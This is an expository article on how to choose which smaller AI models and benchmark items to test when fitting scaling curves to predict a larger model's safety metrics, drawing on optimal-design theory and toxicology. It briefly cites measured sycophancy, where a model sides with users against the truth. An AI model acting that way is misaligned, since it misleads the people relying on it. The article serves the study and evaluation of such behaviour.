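# Choosing which models and benchmark items to test when predicting the safety of larger AI models from smaller ones

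## What is predicted, from which tests, and at what cost

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come in many sizes. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs). Many properties of these models change with size in a fairly regular way, so evaluators sometimes test several smaller models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the value for a larger, untested model, called the target model. Predicting a safety metric, meaning a number measured on a model that bears on harm, can inform decisions to train the target model, release it or prepare safeguards. The prediction's error depends partly on the curve and partly on which tests were used to fit it. Every test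 costs money, so evaluators have to choose which ones to run.

### Why predict at all

The target model often does not exist yet. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, its signatories undertake to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may use time ranges, probability distributions or pooled forecasts, and do not have to fit a curve. They also undertake to run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, which may be levels of training compute, and these evaluations produce the kind of data needed to fit a curve. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a text on the site of the evaluation organisation METR, more specifically commits a developer to using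 scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed set danger thresholds.

Other target models exist, but the evaluator cannot access them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that companies usually keep a model private until they have added safety measures. Outsiders must therefore infer what the earlier version could do.

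A full test can take too long to be practical, even where access is no problem. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task, and according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a large one can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear from week to week. As a first step, the paper proposes a regression that predicts uplift from ordinary benchmark scores. Human trials would be kept for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a threshold.

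### Three kinds of safety metric

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would help a person cause harm. WMDP-Chem measures one such capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. They test knowledge that could enable dangerous work, but are harmless enough that a safety-trained model will still answer them. The metric is the share of correct answers.

A model's harmful tendencies are the harmful things it tends to do when nobody forces it to. A common example is sycophancy, which means siding with a user against the truth. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured sycophancy in the open Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

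Resistance to attack is how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

All three examples are proportions, which is typical. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use a pass/fail proportion as their main or only metric. The paper warns against reading such a proportion as a probability of harm. A model that fails on 2% of a benchmark's prompts does not have a 2% chance of hurting someone, because the prompts are not a sample of real use and the proportion ignores how bad each failure is. Even a perfect prediction of a larger model's benchmark failure rate would therefore not be a prediction of how likely the model is to cause harm.

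Canale also fitted a safety measurement that is not a proportion, the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. In a reanalysis of public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of small open models, the training compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. The paper does not extend this result to current frontier models.

### The curve

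A scaling regression is a curve fitted to a metric as a function of a scale variable, which may be parameter count, training compute or a capability score built from benchmarks. Evaluators nearly always plot parameter count and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

The oldest form is the power law, $E = A N^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is an error, $N$ is the scale, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are the two numbers to estimate. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) applies it to small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and flag, for instance, a false statement or a harmful request. When the probe had to tell true statements from false ones, its error across seven Qwen2.5 models followed the power law with $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$, where $N$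 is in billions of parameters, so each doubling of size multiplied the error by 0.86. The formula gives about 0.059 at 72 billion parameters, where the measured error was 0.056.

That model was included in the fit, so the agreement is not a forecast. Wu and Wei also fitted the smaller models in each family and recorded a prediction for the next larger one before measuring it. Across their tasks and families, the prediction was within 0.02 of the result in 72% of cases. This is one of the few safety-related checks beyond the fitted range, although the metric describes how well a monitor can read the model, not how the model behaves. A difference of 0.02 is also not negligible next to an error of 0.056.

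For a rate, a straight line has an obvious defect. Suppose that a model fails on 30% of prompts and one ten times larger fails on 15%. A line through the two rates reaches zero at the next tenfold step and minus 15% at the one after. The common remedy is to fit the log-odds. For a failure rate $p$ this is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the natural logarithm of failures divided by non-failures. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 10% about -2.2, and a rate of 1% about -4.6. Log-odds can take any value, and every value corresponds to a rate between 0 and 1. In the example, the same two measurements on the log-odds scale lead to predictions of about 6.8% and then 2.9%.

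The log-odds scale also stretches the ends of the range, where many of the rates of interest for safety lie. A drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1% halves the number of failures and changes the log-odds by about 0.70, while a drop from 51% to 50% barely reduces the number of failures and changes the log-odds by only 0.04. At very low rates, the log-odds are almost the same as the logarithm of the rate, so a straight line in log-odds against the logarithm of model scale is close to a power law. A test with no failures has log-odds of minus infinity, so the evaluator has to fit the counts directly or apply a small correction.

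*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents both a power law and a log-odds line, and uses the log-odds line for benchmark errors between 0 and 1. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a comparison by Owen (2024) in which the log-odds form most accurately related scale to benchmark score. Both papers deal with capability scores, and safety researchers do not always use the log-odds form. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) fits the share of safe robot plans against the logarithm of model size across 18 open models, and reports the slopes in percentage points rather than log-odds.

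Turned back into rates, a straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that runs from 0 to 1. Real scores may level off sooner. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25% right however small it is, and mislabelled questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%. Hence a third form, a sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, write as

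$$y = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, $y_0$ is the floor, and $y_0 + L$ is the ceiling; $a$ and $\beta$ determine where the curve rises and how steeply. The curve is more realistic than the straight line, but it has four parameters instead of two, and three or four tested models are too few to estimate all four reliably.

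### Inside the tested range and beyond it

If an evaluator has tested models with 1 and 100 billion parameters, predicting the result for a 30-billion-parameter model is interpolation, and the measurements on either side would reveal a badly wrong curve. Predicting the result for a 1,000-billion-parameter model is extrapolation, with no measurements from larger models to check the curve against. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves for capability benchmarks on later models, but only within the range of compute that the earlier and later models shared, specifically to avoid extrapolation.

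How far a fitted curve can extrapolate seems to vary a good deal. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicts the pass rate of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, from checkpoints trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful as long as the largest fitted checkpoint had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, with a relative error of around 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with a standard sigmoid, which was used to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOPs. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The true score was 25.9%, and a curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute predicted a score 13 percentage points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute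 reduced the error only to 12 points. That prediction was far worse than the Pythia forecasts even though it extrapolated a shorter distance, apparently because nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero, which left no trend to fit.

Both are capability results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the relation between scale and performance has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but that this is an observed regularity and may break down outside past experience. It is also uncertain whether safety metrics follow scale even this well.

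### What the budget buys

An evaluator can spend money on more models, on more items (an item is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark) or on repeated samples, further answers from the same model to the same item. If every item gets the same number of answers, the bill is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i \left(F_i + n_i\, r_i\, c_i\right),$$

where, for model $i$, $F_i$ is the cost of obtaining it, $n_i$ the number of items, $r_i$ the answers per item and $c_i$ the price of one answer.

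$F_i$ ranges from close to zero for a model that anyone can download to hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier system. Small runs can also be expensive in total. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of fitting a scaling law at industrial scale in the millions, and notes that the Chinchilla study of how to divide compute between model size and data drew on more than 400 training runs. Those runs were used to predict training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Predicting a safety metric requires safety tests in addition to the training runs.

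The cost of running a test depends heavily on the model. Cybench, which tests hacking, a dangerous capability, cost an estimated $197.14 to run on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1 at the April 2025 prices in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). Model size only partly explains the difference, since Llama-3.2-90B cost $2.26 on the same test, more than DeepSeek-R1, which has several times as many parameters. In *BixBench3* (2026), a capability test in computational biology, the average cost per task ranged from $0.35 to $129.14 across models.

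Items are cheap to run when the answer is one letter and expensive when the model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, needs about 1,000 task runs per model, each with some 20 turns. The estimated cost is $50 to $500 per model, or 5 to 50 cents a run. Software-engineering benchmarks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites several hundred dollars for one pass over a cheaper benchmark and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a longer one. The number of existing items is also a limit. WMDP-Chem has about 400 questions, so testing a model on more requires writing new ones.

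Repeated samples matter because a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Van Adrichem and colleagues drew 64 answers to each GSM8K problem from every training run in their series. Sampling another answer to an existing item costs as much to run as sampling an answer to a new one, and saves only the work of writing the new item. Ten answers per task on the most expensive model in *Risky-Bench* would cost about $5,000.

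Testing more items or samples cannot remove model scatter, the real differences between models of the same scale. Exhaustively testing one 10-billion-parameter model establishes that model's failure rate, but not how much another model of the same size would differ. Estimating that difference requires testing more models. The evaluator's choice of models, items and repeated samples is called the design. Statisticians use a design criterion to rank designs before any testing, and they compare items using item response theory, which models how difficult and how informative each item is.

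### Models that exist and models trained for the purpose

Using existing models avoids the cost of training new ones. Ruan and colleagues built their curves from about 100 public models and trained none themselves. But evaluators are limited to the models that have been released, and a single family usually has three to five sizes. Models from different families reach different levels of ability with the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues used a capability score instead of compute as their scale variable. Released models also differ in post-training, the training after the main run that includes safety training, and this may well affect a safety metric.

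The alternative is to train a series of models, often called a ladder, in which only scale changes. Van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi, an open ladder with twelve compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs and models of 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Each budget below the largest has three models that differ only in their random seed, which shows some of the variation between otherwise identical runs. Researchers who train their own ladder can choose the scales that help the prediction most, but they have to pay to train every model.

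Canale took an intermediate approach, starting with existing Qwen2.5 models and giving every size the same safety training. This keeps that part of the training fixed without the cost of training models from scratch. Another intermediate approach, available to a developer whose target model is already in training, is to test its partly trained checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes forecasts of what a model will memorise that use both such checkpoints and smaller finished models.

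### A running example

An invented example allows exact numerical comparisons between designs. Suppose an evaluator can test models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and wants to predict the failure rate of a target model with 1,000 billion. Let $x = \log_{10}(N/10^{10})$, where $N$ is the parameter count. The three smaller models then have $x$ values of -1, 0 and +1, and the target has $x = +2$.

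The log-odds of failure, $y$, lie on a straight line apart from scatter:

$$y_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i.$$

The intercept $a$ is the log-odds of failure at 10 billion parameters, and $b$ is the change in log-odds with each tenfold increase in size, negative if larger models fail less. The term $e_i$ is the deviation of tested model $i$ from the line, which combines model scatter with the error from using a finite number of items and samples. These deviations are independent across models, with mean zero and the same standard deviation $s$ at every size. The evaluator must estimate $a$ and $b$ from the tests to predict $a + 2b$, the line's value at the target.

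## How to judge a choice of test models before any result is in

The evaluator in the running example can work out how uncertain the prediction for the target model will be before testing anything. For a straight line, the uncertainty depends on the number of tested models, their sizes and how much they scatter around the line, but not on the results themselves. Statisticians proved most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, for measurements of any kind. It applies to a safety metric only if the metric follows the assumed curve all the way to the target, an assumption the theory gives no way to check.

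### The prediction as a weighted sum

The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which picks the intercept and slope with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances between the line and the measurements. Let $n$ be the number of tested models, $\bar{x}$ the mean of their $x$ values, and

$$S_{xx} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2,$$

which is large when the tested sizes lie far apart. The fitted slope is $\hat{b} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})\,y_i / S_{xx}$, and the fitted line passes through the average measurement $\bar{y}$ at $\bar{x}$. To predict the value at a target $x^*$, the evaluator starts from $\bar{y}$ and follows the slope over the distance $x^* - \bar{x}$:

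$$\hat{y}^* = \bar{y} + \hat{b}\,(x^* - \bar{x}) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})}{S_{xx}}.$$

The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the measurements. The weights depend only on the sizes of the models, and they add up to one because the deviations $x_i - \bar{x}$ sum to zero.

With one model at each of the three sizes, $\bar{x} = 0$ and $S_{xx} = 2$. The weights for the target at $x^* = 2$ are $-2/3$ for the 1-billion model, $1/3$ for the 10-billion model and $4/3$ for the 100-billion model. If the measured log-odds of the 100-billion model are 0.3 too high, the prediction will be 0.4 too high. The smallest model's weight is negative because raising the leftmost point lowers the fitted line at the target.

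The deviations from the line are independent and all have variance $s^2$, so the variance of the weighted sum is $s^2 \sum_i w_i^2$. When the weights are squared and added, the cross terms cancel for the same reason as before, which leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y}^*) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}\right).$$

The term $1/n$ comes from uncertainty about the average level of the line. The other term comes from uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the target's distance from the centre of the tests. For the three models, the variance is $2.33s^2$.

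The evaluator can lower the variance by testing more models, spreading their sizes further apart, or moving their average size closer to the target. The last two conflict, because when the average is near the top of the range, most of the models are large and the spread is small.

This variance describes the error in the line's height at $x^*$. The target model will also deviate from the line, as every model does, which adds the same variance under every design. This added variance doesn't change the ranking of designs, but it makes the differences between them matter less.

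### Three ways to test twelve models

Suppose for now that models of every size cost the same to test, and that the evaluator has the budget for twelve. The obvious choice is to test four at each size. Then $\bar{x} = 0$ and $S_{xx} = 8$, and the variance at the target is $s^2(1/12 + 4/8) = 0.58s^2$.

Models at 10 billion parameters add nothing to $S_{xx}$ because they are at the mean. If the evaluator replaces them and tests six models at each end, $S_{xx}$ rises to 12 and the variance falls to $0.42s^2$.

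Testing nine large models and three small ones is better still. The spread falls to $S_{xx} = 9$, but the mean moves up to $\bar{x} = 0.5$, so the target is 1.5 units from the mean instead of 2. The variance is $s^2(1/12 + 2.25/9) = 0.33s^2$.

With only two model sizes, the line passes through the average measurement at each size. The prediction is 1.5 times the large models' average minus half the small models' average, so an error in the large models' average shifts the prediction three times as much as an equal error in the small models' average. The large models therefore get three times as many tests.

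Nine large models and three small ones give the same precision as 21 models spread evenly over the three sizes, or 15 split equally between the largest and smallest sizes.

The gain looks more modest when expressed in failure rates. Suppose $s = 0.5$ and the line predicts a failure rate of 5% for the target. The range within two standard deviations of that prediction is then about 2.4% to 10% with four models at each size, and about 2.9% to 8.6% with nine large models and three small ones.

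### What counts as best

A different purpose can reverse the ranking of the three designs. To compare purposes, statisticians use the information matrix, which for a line is

$$M = \sum_i f(x_i)\,f(x_i)^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} n & \sum_i x_i \\ \sum_i x_i & \sum_i x_i^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ x \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse matrix $M^{-1}$ times $s^2$ has the variances of the fitted intercept and slope on the diagonal and their covariance off the diagonal. The variance of the prediction at any $x$ is $s^2 f(x)^{\mathsf T} M^{-1} f(x)$, which is the formula above in another form. A table in *D-Optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (Cui, 2022) lists the common design criteria as different ways of reducing this matrix to one number.

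A D-optimal design suits an evaluator who wants to know the whole curve rather than one particular prediction. It maximizes the determinant of $M$, which minimizes the size of the joint confidence region for the intercept and slope. Hoel, in *Efficiency Problems in Polynomial Estimation*, used an equivalent quantity, the generalized variance, to choose test points for polynomial curves. With $n_1$ models at $x_1$ and $n_2$ at $x_2$, the determinant is $n_1 n_2 (x_1 - x_2)^2$. It is largest when the two sizes are as far apart as possible and have equal numbers of models, so the D-optimal design for twelve models puts six at the smallest available size and six at the largest.

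V-optimality and I-optimality are useful when an evaluator has several predictions to make. A V-optimal design minimizes the average prediction variance over a list of points, such as the model sizes a developer plans to release. An I-optimal design minimizes the average over a whole region, using an integral instead of a sum.

If only one quantity matters, the appropriate criterion is c-optimality, which minimizes the variance of the estimate of that quantity. Here the quantity is $a + 2b$.

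The table compares the three designs. The V column averages the variance over the three tested sizes, and the I column averages it over the whole range from 1 to 100 billion parameters on the logarithmic scale.

| Design | D: determinant of $M$ (higher is better) | V: average variance at the tested sizes | I: average variance over the tested range | c: variance at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
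| Four at each size | 96 | $0.167s^2$ | $0.125s^2$ | $0.58s^2$ |
| Six at each end | 144 | $0.139s^2$ | $0.111s^2$ | $0.42s^2$ |
| Nine large, three small | 108 | $0.185s^2$ | $0.148s^2$ | $0.33s^2$ |

Six and six is best on D, V and I, and nine and three is best only for the target. But the V and I columns depend on where the evaluator wants predictions. Averaged over the region from 100 to 1,000 billion parameters, nine and three has the lower variance, at $0.20s^2$ compared with $0.28s^2$ for six and six. "The I-optimal design" is therefore defined only once the evaluator names the region.

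It may seem odd that the D-optimal design does worse at the target, since it estimates both the intercept and the slope more precisely. With six and six, each has a variance of $0.083s^2$. With nine and three, each has a variance of $0.111s^2$, but their errors are now negatively correlated, with a covariance of $-0.056s^2$. When the intercept comes out too high, the slope tends to come out too low, and in the sum $a + 2b$ the two errors partly cancel:

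$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{a} + 2\hat{b}) = s^2\,(0.111 + 4 \times 0.111 - 4 \times 0.056) = 0.33s^2.$$

With six and six there is no correlation, so nothing cancels. The determinant depends on the uncertainty in every direction, but the evaluator cares about only one.

D-optimality is still a sensible choice for interpolation. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance anywhere in the tested range, if the evaluator can divide the tests in any proportions. With six tests at each end of the range, the largest variance is $0.17s^2$, at both ends. With three tests at the 1-billion end and nine at the other, it is $0.33s^2$, at the 1-billion end.

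The nine-and-three design has a variance of $0.33s^2$ both at the smallest tested model, with 1 billion parameters, and at the target, with 1,000 billion. Its variance is smaller everywhere in between. Any other choice of twelve models from the tested range has a larger variance at the target, so nine and three also gives the smallest possible worst case over the whole span. Levine, in *A Problem in Minimax Variance Polynomial Extrapolation*, derived how far beyond the tested range a target must lie for the best design at the target to also give the smallest worst case, for a polynomial of any given degree. For a line, the threshold is exactly $x = 2$, the target in the running example, and it moves towards the edge of the tested range as the degree rises.

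### The best sizes for a target beyond the range

The best design leaves out the 10-billion models entirely, which reflects a general result. Elfving (1952) showed in *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory* that, for a line or any other statistical model with two parameters, the best design for estimating a single quantity never needs more than two kinds of observation, here two model sizes.

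His result has a geometric form that needs almost no calculation. Each available size becomes the point $(1, x)$, paired with its mirror image, $(-1, -x)$. For sizes from 1 to 100 billion parameters, the smallest convex shape around all these points is a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. A line from the centre towards $(1, 2)$, the coefficients of $a + 2b$, leaves the square at $(0.5, 1)$, three quarters of the way from $(-1, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The corner $(1, 1)$ stands for the 100-billion models and $(-1, 1)$ is the mirror image of the 1-billion models, so three quarters of the tests should go to the large models and one quarter to the small ones. The exit point is halfway from the centre to $(1, 2)$. Dividing $s^2/n$ by the square of that fraction gives the variance, $4s^2/n$, which is again $0.33s^2$ with twelve models.

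*Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression* (de la Garza, 1954) proves a related result for polynomials of degree $m$. Any precision that a design achieves with more than $m + 1$ distinct test points can also be achieved with only $m + 1$ points in the same range. For a straight line ($m = 1$), four models at each of the three sizes have the same information matrix as six models with about 1.5 billion parameters and six with about 65 billion.

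Hoel and Levine worked out the best extrapolation design for polynomials of any degree in 1964. Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, give a short proof of the part about how many tests each point should get. Suppose there are as many distinct sizes as parameters in the curve. The curve then passes through the average measurement at each size, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those averages. Let $W_i$ be the weight of the average at size $i$ and $n_i$ the number of models tested there. The variance is

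$$s^2 \sum_i \frac{W_i^2}{n_i} \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{n}\Big(\sum_i |W_i|\Big)^2,$$

where the right-hand side follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when the numbers $n_i$ are proportional to the absolute weights $|W_i|$, so that is the best allocation. For the line, the weights are $3/2$ and $-1/2$, hence the ratio of three to one.

The sizes themselves should be the Chebyshev points. Rescale $x$ so that the tested range runs from -1 to 1, and let $d$ be the degree of the polynomial. The points are then $\cos(k\pi/d)$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, d$. For a line they are the two ends, for a quadratic the ends and the middle, and for a cubic $\pm 1$ and $\pm 0.5$. They do not depend on how far away the target is, although the division of tests among them does. The best achievable variance is

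$$\frac{s^2\,T_d(x^*)^2}{n},$$

where $T_d$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $d$. The first three are $T_1(x) = x$, $T_2(x) = 2x^2 - 1$ and $T_3(x) = 4x^3 - 3x$. At the target, $x^* = 2$, they equal 2, 7 and 26. The best variance is therefore $4s^2/n$ for a line, $49s^2/n$ for a quadratic and $676s^2/n$ for a cubic.

A Chebyshev polynomial stays between -1 and 1 over the tested range and grows faster outside it than any other polynomial of the same degree that stays within those limits. Bos and colleagues prove that finding the fastest-growing such polynomial is the same problem as finding the best extrapolation design. Roughly, adding a polynomial that is small at every tested size to the true curve would hardly change the test results, but it could greatly change the value at the target. The faster such a polynomial can grow, the less we can learn about the target from the tests.

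For a quadratic in the running example, the weights are 1 for the 1-billion models, -3 for the 10-billion models and 3 for the 100-billion models, so the ideal proportions are 1 to 3 to 3. Twelve models can't be split exactly in those proportions, but testing two, five and five gives a variance of $4.1s^2$, close to the minimum of $4.08s^2$. That is about twelve times the best variance for a line. If $s = 0.5$ and the predicted failure rate is 5%, the range within two standard deviations of the prediction is about 0.7% to 28%. The evaluator would have to test 147 models to predict as precisely with a quadratic as with a line fitted to twelve.

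Allowing for a bend in the curve greatly increases the variance of the prediction. But a design with only two sizes cannot reveal a bend, because a line fits any two averages perfectly. Spreading the models evenly, with four at each size, would at least reveal a pronounced bend, and the quadratic prediction from them has a variance of $4.75s^2$, not much above the minimum. The even spread loses some precision if the line is right but offers some protection if it is wrong.

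The formula also shows how much a wider range of sizes helps. Only the size of the smallest model changes between rows of the table. The largest model always has 100 billion parameters and the target has 1,000 billion.

| Tested range (billions of parameters) | Target on the rescaled axis | Best variance, line | Best variance, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 3 | $9s^2/n$ | $289s^2/n$ |
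| 1 to 100 | 2 | $4s^2/n$ | $49s^2/n$ |
| 0.1 to 100 | 1.67 | $2.8s^2/n$ | $20.8s^2/n$ |

Without the 1-billion-parameter models, an evaluator would need more than twice as many tests for the same precision when fitting a line, and almost six times as many when fitting a quadratic. Adding models with 0.1 billion parameters helps less, and only if the same curve describes them. That is doubtful for many safety metrics, because a model that small may be unable to do the task.

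Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965), in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*, extended the theorem from polynomials to curves built from Chebyshev systems. These are families of functions in which, as with polynomials, a combination of $k$ functions can cross zero at most $k - 1$ times in the range. One such curve is a constant plus a power of model size with a known exponent. They used methods from game theory. Hoel (1966), in *A Simple Solution for Optimal Chebyshev Regression Extrapolation*, reached the same extrapolation designs with a shorter derivation.

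### When large models cost more

Nine large models and three small ones are a good choice only if every model costs the same to test. Elfving already discussed observations at different costs, and the solution is a small change to the rule for allocating tests. Suppose a test at size $i$ costs $c_i$. One more test there lowers the variance by about $s^2 W_i^2 / n_i^2$. At the best allocation, the last dollar must buy the same reduction at every size, or the evaluator could gain by moving money. The ratio $W_i^2/(n_i^2 c_i)$ must therefore be equal across sizes, which gives

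$$n_i \propto \frac{|W_i|}{\sqrt{c_i}}.$$

The number of tests a model gets is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost, so a model that costs 100 times as much gets a tenth as many tests as it would at equal prices.

Suppose testing a 100-billion-parameter model costs 100 units and testing a 1-billion-parameter model costs one. Dividing the weights, $3/2$ and $1/2$, by the square roots of these costs gives a ratio of $1.5/10$ to $0.5/1$, so the evaluator should test about 3 large models for every 10 small ones. Testing nine large and three small models costs 903 units and gives a variance of $0.33s^2$. Testing eight large and 27 small models costs 827 units and reduces the variance to $0.29s^2$.

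That is the best ratio for designs with these two sizes. But if a 10-billion-parameter model takes 10 units of the budget, a design with no large models does better under the formula. It would test 68 models of 10 billion parameters and 144 of 1 billion, for 824 units in total, and the variance would be only $0.16s^2$. However, this design predicts across two tenfold steps instead of one, and it could not reveal a bend above 10 billion parameters. It also needs 212 models whose deviations from the line are independent, which hardly any evaluator could find. The variance counts only random error, so a design that minimises it for a given budget may rely on the assumed curve where there is least reason to trust it.

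In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive a similar allocation for predicting the training loss of language models under a compute budget, but leave trying it to future work.

### When the design needs a guess first

For a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the information matrix depends only on the sizes. This is no longer true when the scatter depends on the failure rate. If a model fails on an item with probability $p$ and the evaluator gives it $m$ items, the variance of its measured log-odds is about

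$$\frac{1}{m\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

With 400 items, the standard deviation of the estimated log-odds of failure is 0.10 for a model that fails half the time and 0.36 for one that fails 2% of the time. The precision of a test therefore depends on the failure rate that the evaluator is trying to measure. The same difficulty arises with any curve that is not linear in its parameters, such as a sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling. An evaluator can estimate the sigmoid's steepness only by testing models at sizes where the curve is rising, and nobody knows those sizes before testing.

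The simplest remedy is to guess the parameters and find the best design for that guess. Chernoff proposed this in 1953, and statisticians call the result a locally optimal design. When the log-odds of failure follow a straight line, Cui shows that the locally D-optimal design takes half the answers from a model with a failure rate of about 82% (log-odds of +1.54) and half from one with a failure rate of about 18% (log-odds of -1.54). The calculation accounts for the randomness of individual answers but not for model scatter.

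To convert those failure rates into model sizes, the evaluator has to guess the line's intercept $a$ and slope $b$. Suppose the evaluator guesses that a 10-billion-parameter model fails half the time ($a = 0$) and that the log-odds of failure fall by 2 with each tenfold increase in size ($b = -2$). The test models should then have about 1.7 and 59 billion parameters. If the guessed slope is -1 instead, they should have about 0.29 and 350 billion.

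A wrong guess about the slope can waste many answers. An evaluator who assumes a slope of -2 when the true slope is -1 gets a design that is 75% efficient, meaning that the best design would need only 75% as many answers for the same precision. Assuming -1 when the true slope is -2 lowers efficiency to 58%, because both models then lie so far out on the curve that one fails almost always and the other almost never.

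A Bayesian design is chosen to do best on average over a probability distribution of parameter values, rather than for a single guess. If the evaluator considers the two slopes equally likely and maximises the average logarithm of the determinant, the best two sizes are almost exactly 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. This design avoids the large loss from guessing the wrong slope, since its efficiency is 88% if the true slope is -1 and 94% if it is -2. A maximin design is more cautious and maximises the lowest efficiency over a set of plausible parameter values.

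Sequential designs replace some of the guesswork with data. The evaluator tests a first batch of models, fits the curve, and chooses the next batch as though the fitted parameters were correct, taking into account the information the first batch already provides. The evaluator still has to choose the first batch without data, but a poor choice does less harm when later tests can make up for it.

### Safety extrapolation in toxicology

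Toxicologists have faced a similar problem. A study of a few hundred animals can detect only fairly common harms, so researchers test doses far higher than people encounter and extrapolate to low doses, where the risk is too small to observe. Hoel and Jennrich (1979), in *Optimal Designs for Dose-Response Experiments in Cancer-Research*, developed optimal designs for estimating the response to low doses of carcinogens and examined how well those designs perform when the information used to construct them is wrong.

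Dette, Pepelyshev and Wong (2009), in *Optimal designs for dose-finding experiments in toxicity studies*, sought the best design for estimating the dose that raises the risk of prenatal death in laboratory animals by a given amount. Toxicologists sometimes call this a "virtually safe dose" when the added risk is very low, say one in 10,000. The designs are c-optimal because the aim is to estimate one number, and only locally optimal because the curve is non-linear. Using Elfving's geometry, Dette and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two doses are enough if the added risk is moderate. For very low or very high added risks, the best design has three doses, including no dose and the highest dose.

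In one of their examples, with an added risk of 5%, the best design gives about 40% of the animals no dose, 55% a dose of 0.69 times the maximum, and about 6% the maximum. Spreading the animals equally over five evenly spaced doses is 56% as efficient as the best design. Across their examples, the even spread averaged about 50%, so a laboratory would need roughly twice as many animals to match the best design. In the running example, the even spread over three model sizes is 57% as efficient as the best design, for much the same reason.

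Those efficiencies are calculated assuming that the curve and the guessed parameters are right. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider studied four-parameter dose-response curves, for which the optimal design usually needs only untreated controls and three dose levels. They also measured how much a wrong guess reduces efficiency and how much of that loss a Bayesian design prevents.

In *Experimental design of bioassays for screening and low dose extrapolation*, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration's toxicology centre looked for designs that give the lowest upper bound on the risk at low doses, allowing for a wide range of possible dose-response curves. Testing at zero, a quarter, half and all of the highest tolerable dose did relatively well across these curves, and equal numbers of animals at each dose worked as well as unequal ones. When the shape of the curve is uncertain, a finely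 tuned allocation may lose most of its advantage.

*Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) reports a more discouraging laboratory trial, in which Cui, Collins and colleagues used a two-stage design on sea urchin embryos. A toxicologist chose the first round of doses from experience, and the team computed the later doses from curves fitted to the results. The parameter estimates from the optimal designs were often no better than those from conventional, evenly spaced ones. Cui and colleagues blame regulatory and budget limits, the difficulty of running complicated designs in a working laboratory, and genetic shifts in the animals, rather than the theory. Because of those shifts, parameters estimated from one batch did not carry over reliably to the next. A sequential design for language models could have the same problem, because a newer generation may follow a different line from the one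 fitted to its predecessors.

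## Choosing among models that already exist

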